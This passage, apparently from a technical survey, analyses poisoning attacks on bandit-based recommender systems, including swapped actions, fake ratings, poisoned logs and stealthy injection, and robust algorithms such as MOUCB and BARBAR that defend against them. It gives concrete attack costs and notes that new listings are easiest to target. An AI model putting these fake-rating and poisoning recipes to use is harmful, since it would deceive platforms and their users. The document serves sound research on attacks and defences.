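Suppose the attacker works for restaurant C. Replacing every pick of A and B with C lowers the averages the app sees for A and B to 0.3. C's average is also 0.3, so the three restaurants look the same to the app, and it divides its recommendations among them. No swap can make A or B look worse than C, because C already has the lowest average.

To put C ahead, the attacker has to raise its average by sometimes showing users A when the app has picked C. As in reward poisoning, this takes more tampering than lowering the averages of the other options. Giving C a lead of 0.1 would require a swap in one of every three picks, or about 333,000 in a million rounds.

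Liu and Lai's formal result, in the versions from early 2020, is that an attacker whose cost grows like log T cannot make UCB pick the worst arm in more than

$$T-O(T^{\alpha}),\qquad \alpha<\frac{9}{64K}$$

rounds. In other words, the picks of other arms must grow at least like a small power of T. With ten arms, the exponent is at most 0.014, and T^α is about 1.2 after a million rounds. So at that horizon the theorem says almost nothing. The power of T doesn't even overtake log T until T is around 10^187.

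Liu and Lai strengthened the statement in the journal version later that year by raising the limit on α to 1, which means that the learner picks other arms in a fixed share of all rounds. But one step of the new proof still allows the learner to pick the worst arm about (log T)^(64K/9) times, which with ten arms also exceeds T until T reaches about 10^187.

The conclusion still holds at ordinary horizons, as the example shows. Suppose the attacker has 100 swaps and wants the app to pick C in 900,000 of a million rounds. Spending all 100 swaps on C raises its average only from 0.3 to 0.30003, and its exploration bonus has fallen to about 0.001. Even if A's average were as low as 0.3, UCB would stop picking A only after about 850,000 picks. Together, those picks of A and C would take more than a million rounds, and the attacker has no swaps left to lower A's average anyway.

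An attacker with a larger budget can give C a small lead. A smaller lead takes fewer swaps on picks of C, but the app then picks A and B more often, and each of those picks needs a swap too. In the example, a lead of about 0.01 minimizes the total number of swaps. The attacker replaces one in 29 picks of C with A, and every pick of A or B with C, for a total of about 53,000 swaps. Liu and Lai proved that, for attacks of this kind, the number of swaps must grow at least as fast as T to the power of two thirds, ignoring logarithmic factors. UCB's regret guarantee implies that a budget of that order is also enough.

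An attacker who knows the means and the horizon can promote even the worst arm using on the order of T^(2/3) swaps. That is a vanishing share of T, so the attack succeeds by the usual definition. Liu and Lai's conclusion that no effective attack exists for this target holds only for budgets of order log T. In the example, the attacker would have to swap about 5% of all picks over a million rounds and 0.6% over a billion. Promoting the worst arm takes more than a thousand times as many swaps as promoting the second-worst, which would give a platform far more chances to notice.

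The limit on what a swap can do also helps a defender. Liu and Lai built their robust algorithm, MOUCB, on the fact that a limited number of swaps can shift an arm's average only so far.

### When the worst arm depends on the user

In a contextual bandit, the best and worst restaurants depend on the user. Liu and Lai's 2021 theorems for this setting assume that the target is never the worst arm for any user, which is a much stronger condition than the one for the plain bandit. A steakhouse that is popular overall could still violate it by being the worst choice for vegetarians. If the target is worst for most users, Liu and Lai expect the number of actions the attacker must change to grow in proportion to T.

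Always swapping to the worst arm no longer works well either. LinUCB fits one set of weights to each restaurant's rewards. If the attacker replaces A with C for students and with D for families, no single set of weights fits the rewards recorded for A, and the learner's regret guarantee doesn't cover such rewards.

Liu and Lai solve this by mixing two arms. When the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker tosses a weighted coin and shows the user either the target itself or the worst arm for that user. The probability of showing the target is

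$$\epsilon_t=\frac{(1-\eta)\,m_\dagger-m_{\min}}{m_\dagger-m_{\min}}$$

m_† is the target's expected reward for this user, and m_min is the lowest expected reward of any arm. The margin η has to be small enough that m_min is at most (1 − 2η) times m_† for every user. The formula makes the average reward exactly (1 − η) times the target's.

With η = 0.2, the attacker makes every other restaurant look 20% worse than the target for every user. For a student, the target has an expected reward of 0.5 and the worst restaurant 0.3. The others should look like 0.4, so the attacker swaps in the target half of the time and the worst restaurant the other half. For a family, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.1. The others should look like 0.48, so the attacker shows the target 76% of the time. The resulting pattern is perfectly linear, so the learner fits it easily and estimates that the target is always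 best. At least half of the swaps show the user the target, although the app recommended another restaurant.

If the attacker knows the weights, this attack works against any contextual learner with sublinear regret. Against LinUCB, the number of swaps grows no faster than (log T)².

The black-box attacker doesn't know the weights and has to estimate them from the rewards. It looks for the worst arm with lower confidence bounds, as in the plain bandit. Because the coin flip determines which of the two arms it sees, it divides each reward by the probability of having chosen that arm to keep the estimates unbiased. It also keeps the coin's probability between one half and 1 − η in case the estimates are wrong. This attacker still needs to know η, or a lower bound on it, so it isn't entirely black-box. The bound on the number of rounds in which it changes the action grows like the cube of log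 T.

The abstract describes both costs as logarithmic, which understates their growth. After a million rounds, log T is about 14, its square is 191 and its cube is about 2,600. The constants matter even more. With the dimensions, noise and other settings from Liu and Lai's simulations, η at 0.2 and a target reward of at least 0.5, the white-box bound allows about 19 million swaps in a million rounds, so it excludes nothing. The simulated attacks used far fewer swaps. The theorem shows how the number of swaps grows, but a platform can't use it to predict how many to expect.

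These theorems are still the standard reference. In its review of earlier work, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on tampering with human preference data for language models, cites only Liu and Lai for action poisoning of linear contextual bandits.

### Targets that reward poisoning cannot promote cheaply either

The worst-arm limit comes from the set of restaurants, not from any precaution in the learner. Reward poisoning has similar limits when all arms share one set of weights. The exact test that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved in 2026 generalises one from Wang, Xu and Wang's *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021; conference version 2022).

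Wang and colleagues start with three arms. Suppose two numbers describe each restaurant: how formal it is and how good the food is.

| Restaurant | Formality | Food | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (target) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Casual | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The true weights are 1 for formality and 1 for food. If the learner picks the plain restaurant in nearly every round, it learns from that restaurant's genuine rewards that the weight for food is 1. The attacker can still distort the learner's estimate of the formality weight, w. But the learner's predictions for the other two restaurants are then 2 + w and 2 − w. These add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, while the prediction for the plain restaurant is 1. For example, if the attacker persuades the learner that diners hate formality, the learner recommends the casual restaurant.

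Without the casual restaurant, the attack would work. The attacker could push w down to −2, and the formal restaurant would look worthless.

When a target fails the test, the protection against reward poisoning that Wang and colleagues proved for ordinary LinUCB also applies to swaps, provided the rewards stay within a fixed range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a swap changes the reward by at most 1, so an attacker with few swaps can't do more than one who can change the rewards by a small total amount. The reverse doesn't hold, because in a plain bandit, reward poisoning can promote the worst arm with a total change of order log T, if the attacker can push the other rewards low enough.

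This kind of robustness applies to one target at a time. In the example, the attacker can't promote the plain restaurant but can promote the casual one, by teaching the learner the weights −1 and 0. The casual restaurant's true reward is also 1, so the platform loses 2 per round, the same as it would have with the plain one. An attacker who only wants to damage the platform can therefore do just as much harm without promoting the plain restaurant. The result also depends on how the designer describes the arms. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that a conclusion about a linear model may not hold for the real environment it represents.

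The test requires the target's true reward, which an attacker may not know, so Wang and colleagues designed a two-stage attack. For roughly the first √T rounds, the attacker feeds the learner rewards from an invented problem in which the target is the best arm. The learner picks the target, and the attacker uses the real rewards from those picks to estimate the target's true reward. In the second stage, the attacker runs the test with this estimate. If the target passes, the attacker makes one large correction to the target's reward to cancel the effect of the first stage, and from then on changes only the rewards of the other arms.

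Against LinUCB, this attack requires total manipulation on the order of T^(3/4), or about 32,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. This is far more than the logarithmic amount required for separate arms. The test can err in either direction when the estimate is poor. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewards follow different distributions in the two stages, so a learner that checks for sudden changes could detect the attack. They leave attacks on such a learner to future work.

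### Choosing several arms at once

Many apps show a list of restaurants instead of just one. In a *combinatorial bandit*, the learner picks a set of arms in each round and sees a separate outcome for some or all of them. An app that lists five out of 50 restaurants has more than two million possible sets to choose from, even if the order doesn't matter. If the number of changes an attack needed grew with the number of sets, the attack could count as successful in theory and still need more changes than there are rounds.

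Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore count a problem as attackable only if the cost is a vanishing share of T and the number of rounds before the attack takes hold grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of individual arms. Their attacker is a reward poisoner, and the cost is the number of individual outcomes that it changes. The attack sets the outcome of every arm outside the target set to zero. It works if the target set is then the best one left:

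$$\Delta_S=r_S(\mu)-\max_{S'\neq S} r_{S'}(\mu_S)$$

r_S(μ) is the expected reward of the target set S, and μ_S is the list of means with every arm outside S set to zero. If Δ_S is positive, the attack succeeds. If it is negative, no cheap attack exists against some standard learners. The theorem leaves out the case of exactly zero, where the result depends on how the learner breaks ties.

For recommendation lists, the gap is never negative. Suppose users scan the list and click on the first restaurant they like. Any other list of the same length contains at least one restaurant whose clicks the attacker has erased, so it can't do better than the target list. The attacker controls which restaurants appear but not their order. The gap is also never negative when the task is to connect all the points of a network at the lowest cost, because every solution uses the same number of links.

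Finding the shortest route is different because routes can have different numbers of roads. Suppose each road has a delay between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants drivers to take a stretch of three roads with average delays of 0.8 each, or 2.4 in total. The alternative has only two roads, so even if the attacker reports the maximum delay on both, it adds up to 2 and still looks faster. The attacker can't report a delay above 1, just as an attacker who swaps arms can't substitute one worse than the worst arm.

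Balasubramanian and colleagues also found a case in which the attack's success depends on what the attacker knows. In a plain bandit, an attacker who doesn't know the means can learn them during the attack with little extra effort. In their constructed example, only one of n candidate sets is a feasible target, and the attacker can find out which one only by steering the learner to each candidate in turn. To promote the first candidate, the attacker has to lower the learner's averages for certain arms in the others. To move on to the second, it has to raise one of those averages again. The only other set that reveals this arm also reveals the corresponding arms of all the other candidates, so raising its average adds observations of those arms too and makes their averages harder to move later. Each step takes about 1/ε times as many rounds as the one before, where ε is a small gap between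 the arms' means. With ε at 0.1, the tenth candidate would take on the order of a billion rounds.

From this example, Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that attacks on combinatorial bandits may be extremely difficult in practice, because attackers rarely know the environment. Their other results support a narrower claim. An attacker who picks a target at random and runs the simple attack will succeed whenever the target's gap is positive. For recommendation lists, almost every target has a positive gap, so the attacker has little need to know the means. For shortest routes, the gap can be positive or negative, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open what an attacker can do without knowing the delays.

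## Theorems for attackers limited to fake accounts, valid ratings or old data

The attacker in most of the theorems above can alter the feedback in any round by any amount. In the November 2026 version of their paper on fake data injection, Zeng and colleagues object that real attackers can rarely do either. They also object that the model of Jun and colleagues makes the attacker too weak in one respect, because it allows changes only to the reward of the arm the learner has just picked, while a fake user can rate any restaurant.

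Rangi et al. and Ma and Zhou had already answered the objection about size by keeping every altered reward within the allowed range, but their attackers still had to be able to act in any round.

### From one impossible record to a batch of valid ones

Suppose again that A has a mean reward of 0.6 and B has 0.5, the noise σ is 0.1, and the learner runs UCB for a million rounds. The learner has 100 genuine rewards from A so far. If it gets no more, A's exploration bonus will be only 0.11 in the last round:

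$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{N_A}}=0.3\sqrt{\frac{13.8}{100}}\approx 0.11$$

An attacker who lowers A's average to 0.39 can therefore stop. The learner won't pick A again before the end, so it won't collect the real rewards that would correct the average. If values are unbounded, one fake record of about −21 is enough, compared with real rewards of around 0.6.

With valid ratings the attacker needs a batch. If ℓ is the level to which A's average must fall and r_min is the lowest valid rating, the number of fake ratings is

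$$n=\frac{\hat\mu_A-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}\,N_A$$

or about 55 ratings of zero in the example. The formula is cautious, because fake ratings also raise A's count and so shrink its bonus. In fact 48 would do. The ratings don't all have to be zero, but a more natural mixture costs more: with an average of 0.2, the formula gives 112. An attacker who doesn't know B's mean has to add a margin for error as well.

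A sudden run of terrible ratings might alert the platform, so Zeng and colleagues also analyse an attacker who adds ratings in small batches with pauses in between. For this to work, the learner must not go back to A during a pause. In the example, a first batch of 30 zeros fails because A's bonus immediately makes up the difference. A first batch of 40 keeps A out until about round 2,800, and one of 45 until about round 158,000. The attacker therefore has to add most of the ratings together and can spread out only the last few.

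The result extends to any learner that pulls an arm only a limited number of further times while that arm's average reward stays below another's. These learners include UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy with shrinking exploration. Against UCB, the number of fake records the attacker uses grows like log T.

The theorem, though, requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest rating by more than three times β(1), the error margin after a single observation. For rewards of 0 or 1, with ten arms and 95% confidence, three times β(1) is 5.4, but the gap can be at most 1, so the theorem as stated never applies to clicks or bookings. The proof only requires the gap to exceed three times the margin at the moment of injection. After 1,000 genuine rewards from the target, that is about 0.3, so a target with a mean of 0.5 qualifies. The attack can therefore work on such a platform, but only once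 the target has accumulated enough genuine rewards.

A more serious limit is that the proofs assume the learner gets genuine feedback only on the arm it picks. Real diners also find restaurants through friends or by walking past, and rate them afterwards. Suppose such diners rate A in 1% of rounds. Over a million rounds they leave 10,000 ratings averaging 0.6, and the attacker needs at least 2,000 zeros to hold the average at 0.5. Over ten million rounds it needs 20,000. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the number of fake ratings needed may then grow in proportion to T, in which case the attack no longer counts as successful.

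### Fake records in an old log

Companies often start a learner from historical data. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) studies an attacker who adds fake but valid records to that data before launch and has no access afterwards. The attacker can read the genuine records and knows the learner's rule and T. It aims to make UCB pick the target in every round after launch, and the paper measures the attack by the number of fake records added.

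The attacker must give each rival enough bottom ratings to keep its bonus small until the end. If the target stays at least ρ above the lowest rating, a rival with an average near the minimum must have a bonus below ρ, which takes about 9σ² log T/ρ² ratings. The total across K options is therefore of order K log T. The attacker doesn't need to raise the target's ratings if its genuine mean is already high enough. With ten restaurants, rewards of 0 or 1 and a million rounds, promoting a restaurant with a mean of 0.5 takes about 124 bottom ratings per rival, or about 1,100 in all.

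The number of records needed rises quickly for worse targets. At a mean of 0.1 the same method takes up to 28,000 records, and at 0.01 it takes more records than there are rounds. The rivals' averages are already at the bottom of the scale and can't be lowered further, but those arms still have their exploration bonuses, so the attacker has to raise the target instead.

Raising the target is expensive because genuine feedback dilutes the fake ratings. To keep the target's average ρ above its true level through T rounds, the attacker needs about ρT top ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The total number of records is then roughly

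$$\rho T+(K-1)\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\rho^2}$$

A larger ρ means more ratings for the target and fewer for the rivals. The sum is smallest when the target gets twice as many fake records as all the rivals together, and it grows like

$$T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$$

When K is 10 and T is one million, this expression is about 52,000, while K log T is 138. With the constants included, the attacker needs about 124,000 records, of which 82,000 are top ratings for the target.

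Zeng and colleagues proved that no attack with the same aim can do substantially better against UCB when the target's mean is this close to the minimum. Any attack that uses close to the fewest possible records must also put about two thirds of them on the target, so it has to promote the target, as sellers do when they buy five-star reviews for their own products. Against epsilon-greedy, the attack puts only half of the records on the target, since extra records don't reduce random exploration.

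Liu and Lai found the same power of two thirds for an attacker who swaps arms to promote the worst one. It arises in both cases because the attacker can't push the rivals' rewards below a certain level, and the target's reward is already at that level.

Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to a real company. First, the log of genuine records must be small, with a fixed number of records per arm however long the horizon. Second, the attacker can rely on the less demanding method only if the log shows that the target's mean is well above the minimum. Five genuine ratings are too few to show this for any restaurant at 95% confidence, and a restaurant with a mean of 0.5 needs about 130. Until the log has enough ratings, an attacker who wants the guarantee has to use the more demanding method, even if the restaurant is quite good.

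### Attackers who cannot see the learner

The log attacker acts before the learner makes any choices. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) had already shown that an attacker can poison a live learner without seeing its choices, a restriction the corruption model imposes.

The attack has two phases. In the first, every arm returns a reward of 0, so all arms look equally bad and the learner spreads its picks among them, which gives each rival a long record of zeros. In the second, the target returns 1 and the others still return 0, until the target is clearly ahead. The attacker then stops. The target's average drifts back towards its true mean μ, but the rivals' averages are near zero and the learner seldom picks them.

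Against UCB and Thompson sampling, the attack corrupts on the order of K log T/μ² rounds. The attacker needs an estimate of μ but no information about the learner's picks. Like the low-corruption attack on a log, this attack requires a target that is good enough. With ten arms and a million rounds, K log T/μ² exceeds T once μ falls below about 0.012. The 2026 attack on logs also covers targets below that point, but it requires more corruption.

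Xu and colleagues also proved a broader theorem about learners that use only each arm's average and count and that have sublinear regret without an attack. For every such learner, there is some bandit problem in which corrupting a vanishing share of rounds makes its regret grow in proportion to T. The theorem does not show that this happens in every bandit problem.

Exp3 doesn't belong to this class, and here its guarantee protects it because corrupting C rounds can add only about 2C to its regret. Ma and Zhou could steer it because their attacker saw each pick before corrupting the feedback. Keeping the choice secret until the feedback is in therefore helps a learner that chooses at random, but it helps UCB much less because UCB's choices follow from its past data.

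In *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025) extended the attack to ranked lists. They proved that the number of manipulated rounds grows like log T for two UCB-based ranking algorithms, one for users who click the first item they like and one for users who may click several. They picture the attackers as ordinary people who coordinate their clicks, perhaps to promote worthwhile content that would otherwise get few clicks.

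Calling these people "ordinary" understates how much they have to organise. They must supply all the feedback in the attack's active phases, with no genuine users in between. In one of the paper's examples, with ten films and lists of three, those phases last 11,265 rounds out of 500,000, so the first 11,265 visitors would all have to come from the group. That is possible on a site with no other visitors yet, but hard to imagine on a busy one.

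### Attackers who must pass a statistical test

None of the attacks so far has to get past a learner that checks its data. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, added a simple check. After each pick, the learner computes an interval around the arm's average, with the same error margin β that Jun and colleagues used. If nobody has tampered with the rewards, all the intervals for one arm should contain its true mean and therefore overlap. The learner declares an attack when they no longer have any point in common:

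$$\bigcap_{s\le t}\big(\hat\mu_i(s)-\beta(N_i(s)),\ \hat\mu_i(s)+\beta(N_i(s))\big)=\varnothing$$

The probability of a false alarm over the whole horizon is at most δ.

Classic attacks tend to fail this test when the gap is large, because they leave an arm's first rewards unchanged and then push its average down. To stay undetected, the attacker can't push the average more than about β(1) below the first recorded reward. For UCB and epsilon-greedy, Wang and colleagues proved that an undetected attack almost certainly fails if the first arm's first reward exceeds the target's mean by more than β(1). If the difference is smaller, they give an attack that usually succeeds, with a total change to the rewards of order log T.

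The protection is weak when rewards are noisy. In the two-restaurant example, β(1) is 0.31, while A's lead over B is 0.1. For bookings, β(1) is 1.56, larger than any difference between two numbers from 0 to 1. (The stealthy attack needs access in every round and the ability to make changes of any size, so as written it wouldn't work on bookings.) The test also detects only change, so it misses the constant attack, which cuts every reward of the rival arms by the same amount from the start.

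The same test would catch some fake-account attacks and miss others. It would catch the 48 zeros in the earlier example, because A's interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.65 after 100 genuine ratings and from 0.36 to 0.45 after the fake ones. It would miss bottom ratings in a nearly empty log, because the interval after five genuine ratings covers practically the whole scale. The 82,000 top ratings for a terrible restaurant would pass at first, but real diners would then pull its average down, and the test would detect the attack within a few thousand rounds. The test is therefore weakest against a modest number of bad reviews for restaurants that hardly anyone has rated yet.

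### Restaurants that inflate only their own ratings

A restaurant doesn't need fake accounts to influence its ratings. It can give customers discounts or free dishes. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, treat each arm as a player who wants the learner to pick it as often as possible. Arm i can change its own rewards by a total of at most B_i and can't touch anyone else's. They proved that the learner's regret is then at most of order

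$$\max\{B,\ K\log T\}$$

where B is the sum of all the budgets. The result holds for ordinary UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, with no special defence.

The proof rests on dilution. If restaurant B spends its whole budget, its average rises by the budget divided by its number of picks. Once the learner has picked it often enough, the rise is less than a third of the gap to A, and A's lead becomes visible again. For UCB, the expected number of picks of arm i is at most

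$$\max\Big\{\frac{3B_i}{\Delta_i},\ \frac{81\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta_i^2}\Big\}+3$$

where Δ_i is now the amount by which the best arm's mean exceeds arm i's.

In the two-restaurant example, a reward poisoner who cut A's rewards by a total of 25 units won 999,876 rounds for B. If B adds 25 units to its own rewards instead, the bound allows it about 1,100 rounds. To win half of the million rounds, B would have to add more than 16,000 units.

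Feng and colleagues showed that the bound is tight up to constants. Against UCB, an arm's best strategy is to spend its whole budget the first time the learner picks it, whatever the other arms do. If rewards have a maximum, the arm should raise each one to the maximum until the budget runs out. When all arms behave this way, the learner's regret grows in proportion to the total budget, so the protection disappears if restaurants can afford to subsidise a fixed share of all meals.

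The upper bound also holds if a single adversary controls every arm except the best one and can lower those arms' rewards as well as raise them. It covers tactics such as free desserts, but not sabotage that lowers the best arm's rewards. The classic attack gets nearly all its power from this kind of sabotage, and fake accounts make it possible again, because B's owner can use them to leave bad reviews for A.

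Later work tries to give arms a reason to report truthfully instead of limiting the damage from false reports. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) gives arms a bonus that makes truthful reporting their best strategy whatever the other arms do. *COBRA* (2025) uses other arms' reports to identify false descriptions in a contextual bandit. *MESHA* (2026) compares the rewards predicted by an arm's description with those users actually give, and eliminates the arm if they differ too much. *COBRA* and similar designs don't rely on a bounded budget. Such rules work on restaurants that want to remain on the platform, but not on anonymous accounts that have nothing to lose.

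### Which parts of the threat survive

Attackers can steer a bandit learner without impossible values or continuous access. A few hundred or a few thousand valid ratings can be enough, provided that some of them count against the best arm. But not every arm is easy to promote. Under realistic limits, a poor target can take more than a hundred thousand fake records in a million rounds, and a seller who only improves its own ratings gets exposure roughly in proportion to what it spends.

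The timing of an attack matters more than the classic theorems suggest. When the log is nearly empty, 124 bottom ratings can keep the learner from choosing a rival option for a million rounds. If the rival already has 50,000 genuine ratings averaging 0.6, lowering its average to match a target's 0.5 takes at least 10,000 zeros. New platforms and newly listed options are therefore much easier to attack than established ones.

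Even the fake-account theorems describe a learner that gives every record the same weight, whoever submitted it. Zeng and colleagues leave out user identities, filters that adapt to attacks, and recommendations based on the tastes of similar users. They also leave open whether the results hold for contextual bandits, the kind that Yahoo and MSN used to recommend news.

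## How limits on an attack are built into robust algorithms

An attacker's budget limits how far the attacker can move a learner's averages. A designer who knows this limit can make the learner wait until it has enough data that no attack within the budget could have reversed the ranking of the arms. Many robust bandit algorithms work this way, so they are a good test of the claim that designers need to know the limits of an attack.

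### How far a budget can move an average

Suppose the learner has picked arm i N_i times, and the attacker has changed the rewards by a total of at most C. Each change enters the average divided by N_i, so

$$|\tilde\mu_i-\hat\mu_i|\ \le\ \frac{C}{N_i}$$

μ̃_i is the average that the learner records and μ̂_i is the average of the genuine rewards. The limit holds however the attacker times the changes and whatever it can see. A budget of 100 can move an average over 200 picks by 0.5, but an average over 10,000 picks by only 0.01.

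Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, add this limit to the margin that the learner already allows for noise:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{N_i}}+\frac{C}{N_i}$$

If the attacker keeps to the budget, every arm's true mean stays within this margin of its recorded average with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner uses the margin for *successive elimination*. It picks the remaining arms in turn, and drops an arm for good once the top of that arm's interval falls below the bottom of another's. With the extra term, the learner almost certainly keeps the best arm. Without it, an attacker could spoil that arm's first few rewards, and the learner would then drop the arm and never collect the data to correct the mistake.

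The price is that worse arms survive longer too. Take an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best, a budget of 100, and no noise. The learner drops the arm when its recorded average is 2C/N below the best arm's. An attack may be hiding up to C/N of the gap in each of the two averages, so the learner is sure to drop the arm once 4C/N is down to 0.1. That happens after 4,000 picks of the arm, at a loss of 400. For any gap Δ, the arm lasts for at most 4C/Δ picks and each one loses Δ, so the loss is at most 4C whatever the gap. (The attacker has one budget for both arms, so a more careful count gives 3C.)

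Noise slows elimination, but the protection still adds little loss compared with the damage it prevents. In the earlier example with bookings of 0 or 1, an attacker erased about 620 bookings and made UCB lose about 100,000. With C set to 620, successive elimination would drop the worse restaurant after at most 70,000 picks at 95% confidence, losing about 7,000 bookings. With no allowance for an attack, the corresponding figures are 29,000 picks and 2,900 bookings.

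The learner has part of this extra loss even if nobody attacks. In the noise-free example, it would still need 2,000 picks to drop the worse arm and would lose 200 in the process. Lykouris and colleagues regard this as the method's main drawback. Setting C too low is more dangerous, because an attack slightly larger than C can make the learner drop the best arm and lose a fixed amount in every later round.

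*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proved that, with K arms, the extra loss is of order KC when the attacker sees each pick before changing the reward. The 2018 theorem had an extra factor of 1/Δ, although the 2018 paper had already remarked that this factor could be removed.

Wang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the order KC. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 0.1 and the others give nothing, and the attacker changes the good arm's reward to zero whenever the learner picks it. With a budget of 100, the attacker can do this for 1,000 picks, during which all ten arms look identical. After 5,000 rounds, at least five arms have had no more than 1,000 picks each, and any of them could be the good one. If one of them is, the learner has picked other arms at least 4,000 times and lost at least 400 in reward.

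The same arithmetic applies to fake ratings. If m of an arm's N records are fake and ratings run from 0 to 1, the fakes can move the average by at most m/N. A platform that can cap the number of fake accounts can therefore base C on that cap.

### The same step when the attacker swaps arms

Liu and Lai applied the idea to action poisoning in *MOUCB*, short for maximum offset upper confidence bound. A swapped reward comes from another arm on the list, so each swap can mislead the learner by at most the difference between the best and worst means. If the attacker makes at most A swaps, then with high probability

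$$\mu_i\ \le\ \tilde\mu_i+\beta(N_i)+\frac{A}{N_i}\,(\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min})$$

where β is a margin for noise. The last term is the largest offset that the swaps could have caused.

The learner doesn't know the difference between the best and worst means, so it has to estimate that as well. MOUCB starts by picking every arm 2A times, which takes 2AK rounds. At most A of these picks can be swaps, so the swaps can hide at most half of the true difference. Doubling the observed difference, with margins for noise, is therefore enough to cover the true one. From then on, the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

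$$\tilde\mu_i+\beta(N_i)+\frac{2A}{N_i}\max_{j,k}\big\{\tilde\mu_j-\tilde\mu_k+\beta(N_j)+\beta(N_k)\big\}$$

Liu and Lai proved that MOUCB's regret is of order max(log T, A). In the earlier example with three restaurants, 31 swaps made UCB lose about 100,000 in a million rounds. MOUCB with A set to 100 would spend its first 600 rounds on forced picks, and the theorem limits its total loss to about 270 at 95% confidence.

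The forced picks become a problem when there are many arms. To protect against 1,000 swaps, a platform with 1,000 restaurants would have to make two million forced picks before it could choose freely. The noise margin must also be √K times wider than usual, because one arm's record may mix rewards from all K arms.

Liu and Lai's claim that existing defences did not apply to swaps is too strong when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A swap then changes the reward by at most 1, so successive elimination with C set to A already gives protection. MOUCB has a smaller offset when the arms are close together, and it also works when rewards are unbounded. But this case is weaker evidence than it first appears that defences leave gaps against attacks their designers didn't plan for. Defences that rely on random choice are better evidence of such gaps.

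### When the adversary has to move first

In the corruption model, the adversary alters the rewards before the learner chooses. Lykouris and colleagues used this model to design an algorithm that resists attacks without sacrificing performance when nobody attacks.

Suppose the adversary's budget is 100. The learner keeps two copies of successive elimination, a fast one and a slow one. In each round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/100 and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary must act before this draw, so on average about one unit of its budget reaches the slow copy, and with 95% probability no more than about six units do. The slow copy therefore needs only a small allowance for corruption, and whenever it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too.

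If the learner doesn't know the budget, it runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, or 20 for a million rounds. Each copy, or *layer*, runs half as often as the one before. Whatever the budget, some layer runs so rarely that almost none of the corruption reaches it. But with a budget of C, that layer takes about C times as long to rule out a bad arm, and the faster layers can keep picking it in the meantime. This multiplies the ordinary regret by about KC.

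Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this factor with a separate term of order KC. Their algorithm, *BARBAR*, is named for "Bad Arms get Recourse" because it never permanently drops an arm. It runs in epochs of increasing length, picking arms at random and picking an arm less often if it did badly in the previous epoch. It uses only the previous epoch's data, so old corruption gradually loses its effect. The algorithm doesn't need the budget as an input.

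The random order protects the arms with few picks. Suppose an epoch lasts 100,000 rounds and a bad-looking arm gets 1,000 picks at unpredictable moments. If an adversary applies 100 units of corruption to that arm before seeing the picks, only about one unit lands on them, which moves the arm's average by 0.001. An adversary who can see the picks can apply all 100 units to them and move the average by 0.1, a hundred times as much.

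So neither BARBAR's guarantee nor the multi-layer algorithm's carries over to the attack model. Both teams stated the assumption clearly, and Gupta and colleagues note that a round's corruption must not depend on the learner's choice in that round.

A defence against an attacker who sees each pick can still use random choice. Algorithms such as Exp3 scale up the rewards of rarely picked arms, so an attacker who waits for those picks has more effect per unit of corruption. Di and Gu (2026) address this weakness in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Their learner, which needs to know C, also picks at random but directly limits how much any one reward can influence its estimates.

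### When the learner does not know the budget

Wang and colleagues also designed an algorithm for an attacker who sees each pick and whose budget the learner doesn't know. It eliminates arms in phases, each twice as long as the last. It assumes a large attack budget early on, when it has little data and a wrong elimination could lose a lot of reward, and a smaller one as it goes on.

At some point the assumed budget falls below the true one, and the attacker may then be able to get the best arm dropped. But the phases are long by that time, so the attacker can only change the verdict between arms that are close. Suppose there are two arms, a million rounds and a true budget of 100. The assumed budget falls below 100 when the phases are about T/C, or 10,000, rounds long. Each arm gets 5,000 picks in such a phase, so the attacker can move an average by 0.02. If the learner ends up with an arm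 that is worse by that amount, it loses up to 20,000 over the whole horizon. In general, the loss from the attack is of order

$$\frac{KC}{T/C}\times T = KC^2$$

and the full regret bound is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The table compares the part of each regret bound that depends on the budget, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column assumes ten arms, a budget of 100 and a gap of 0.1 between the best arm and each of the others.

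| Algorithm | Covers an attacker who sees each pick | Must know C | Extra regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with widened intervals | Yes | Yes | KC | 1,000 |
| Multi-layer elimination | No | No | KC times the sum of 1/Δ | 90,000 |
| BARBAR | No | No | KC | 1,000 |
| Phased elimination | Yes | No | KC² | 100,000 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner can't lose more than T over T rounds, so a bound above T guarantees nothing. With a million rounds, KC² reaches T at a budget of about 316 for ten arms and about 700 for two. In the two-restaurant example, always picking the worse restaurant loses 100,000 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing above a budget of about 220. When the budget is known and there are ten arms, KC reaches T only at a budget of 100,000.

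### Why robustness costs ordinary performance

A proof with only two arms shows that a small attack can ruin any learner that does very well without one, so the C² term is not just a weakness of this algorithm.

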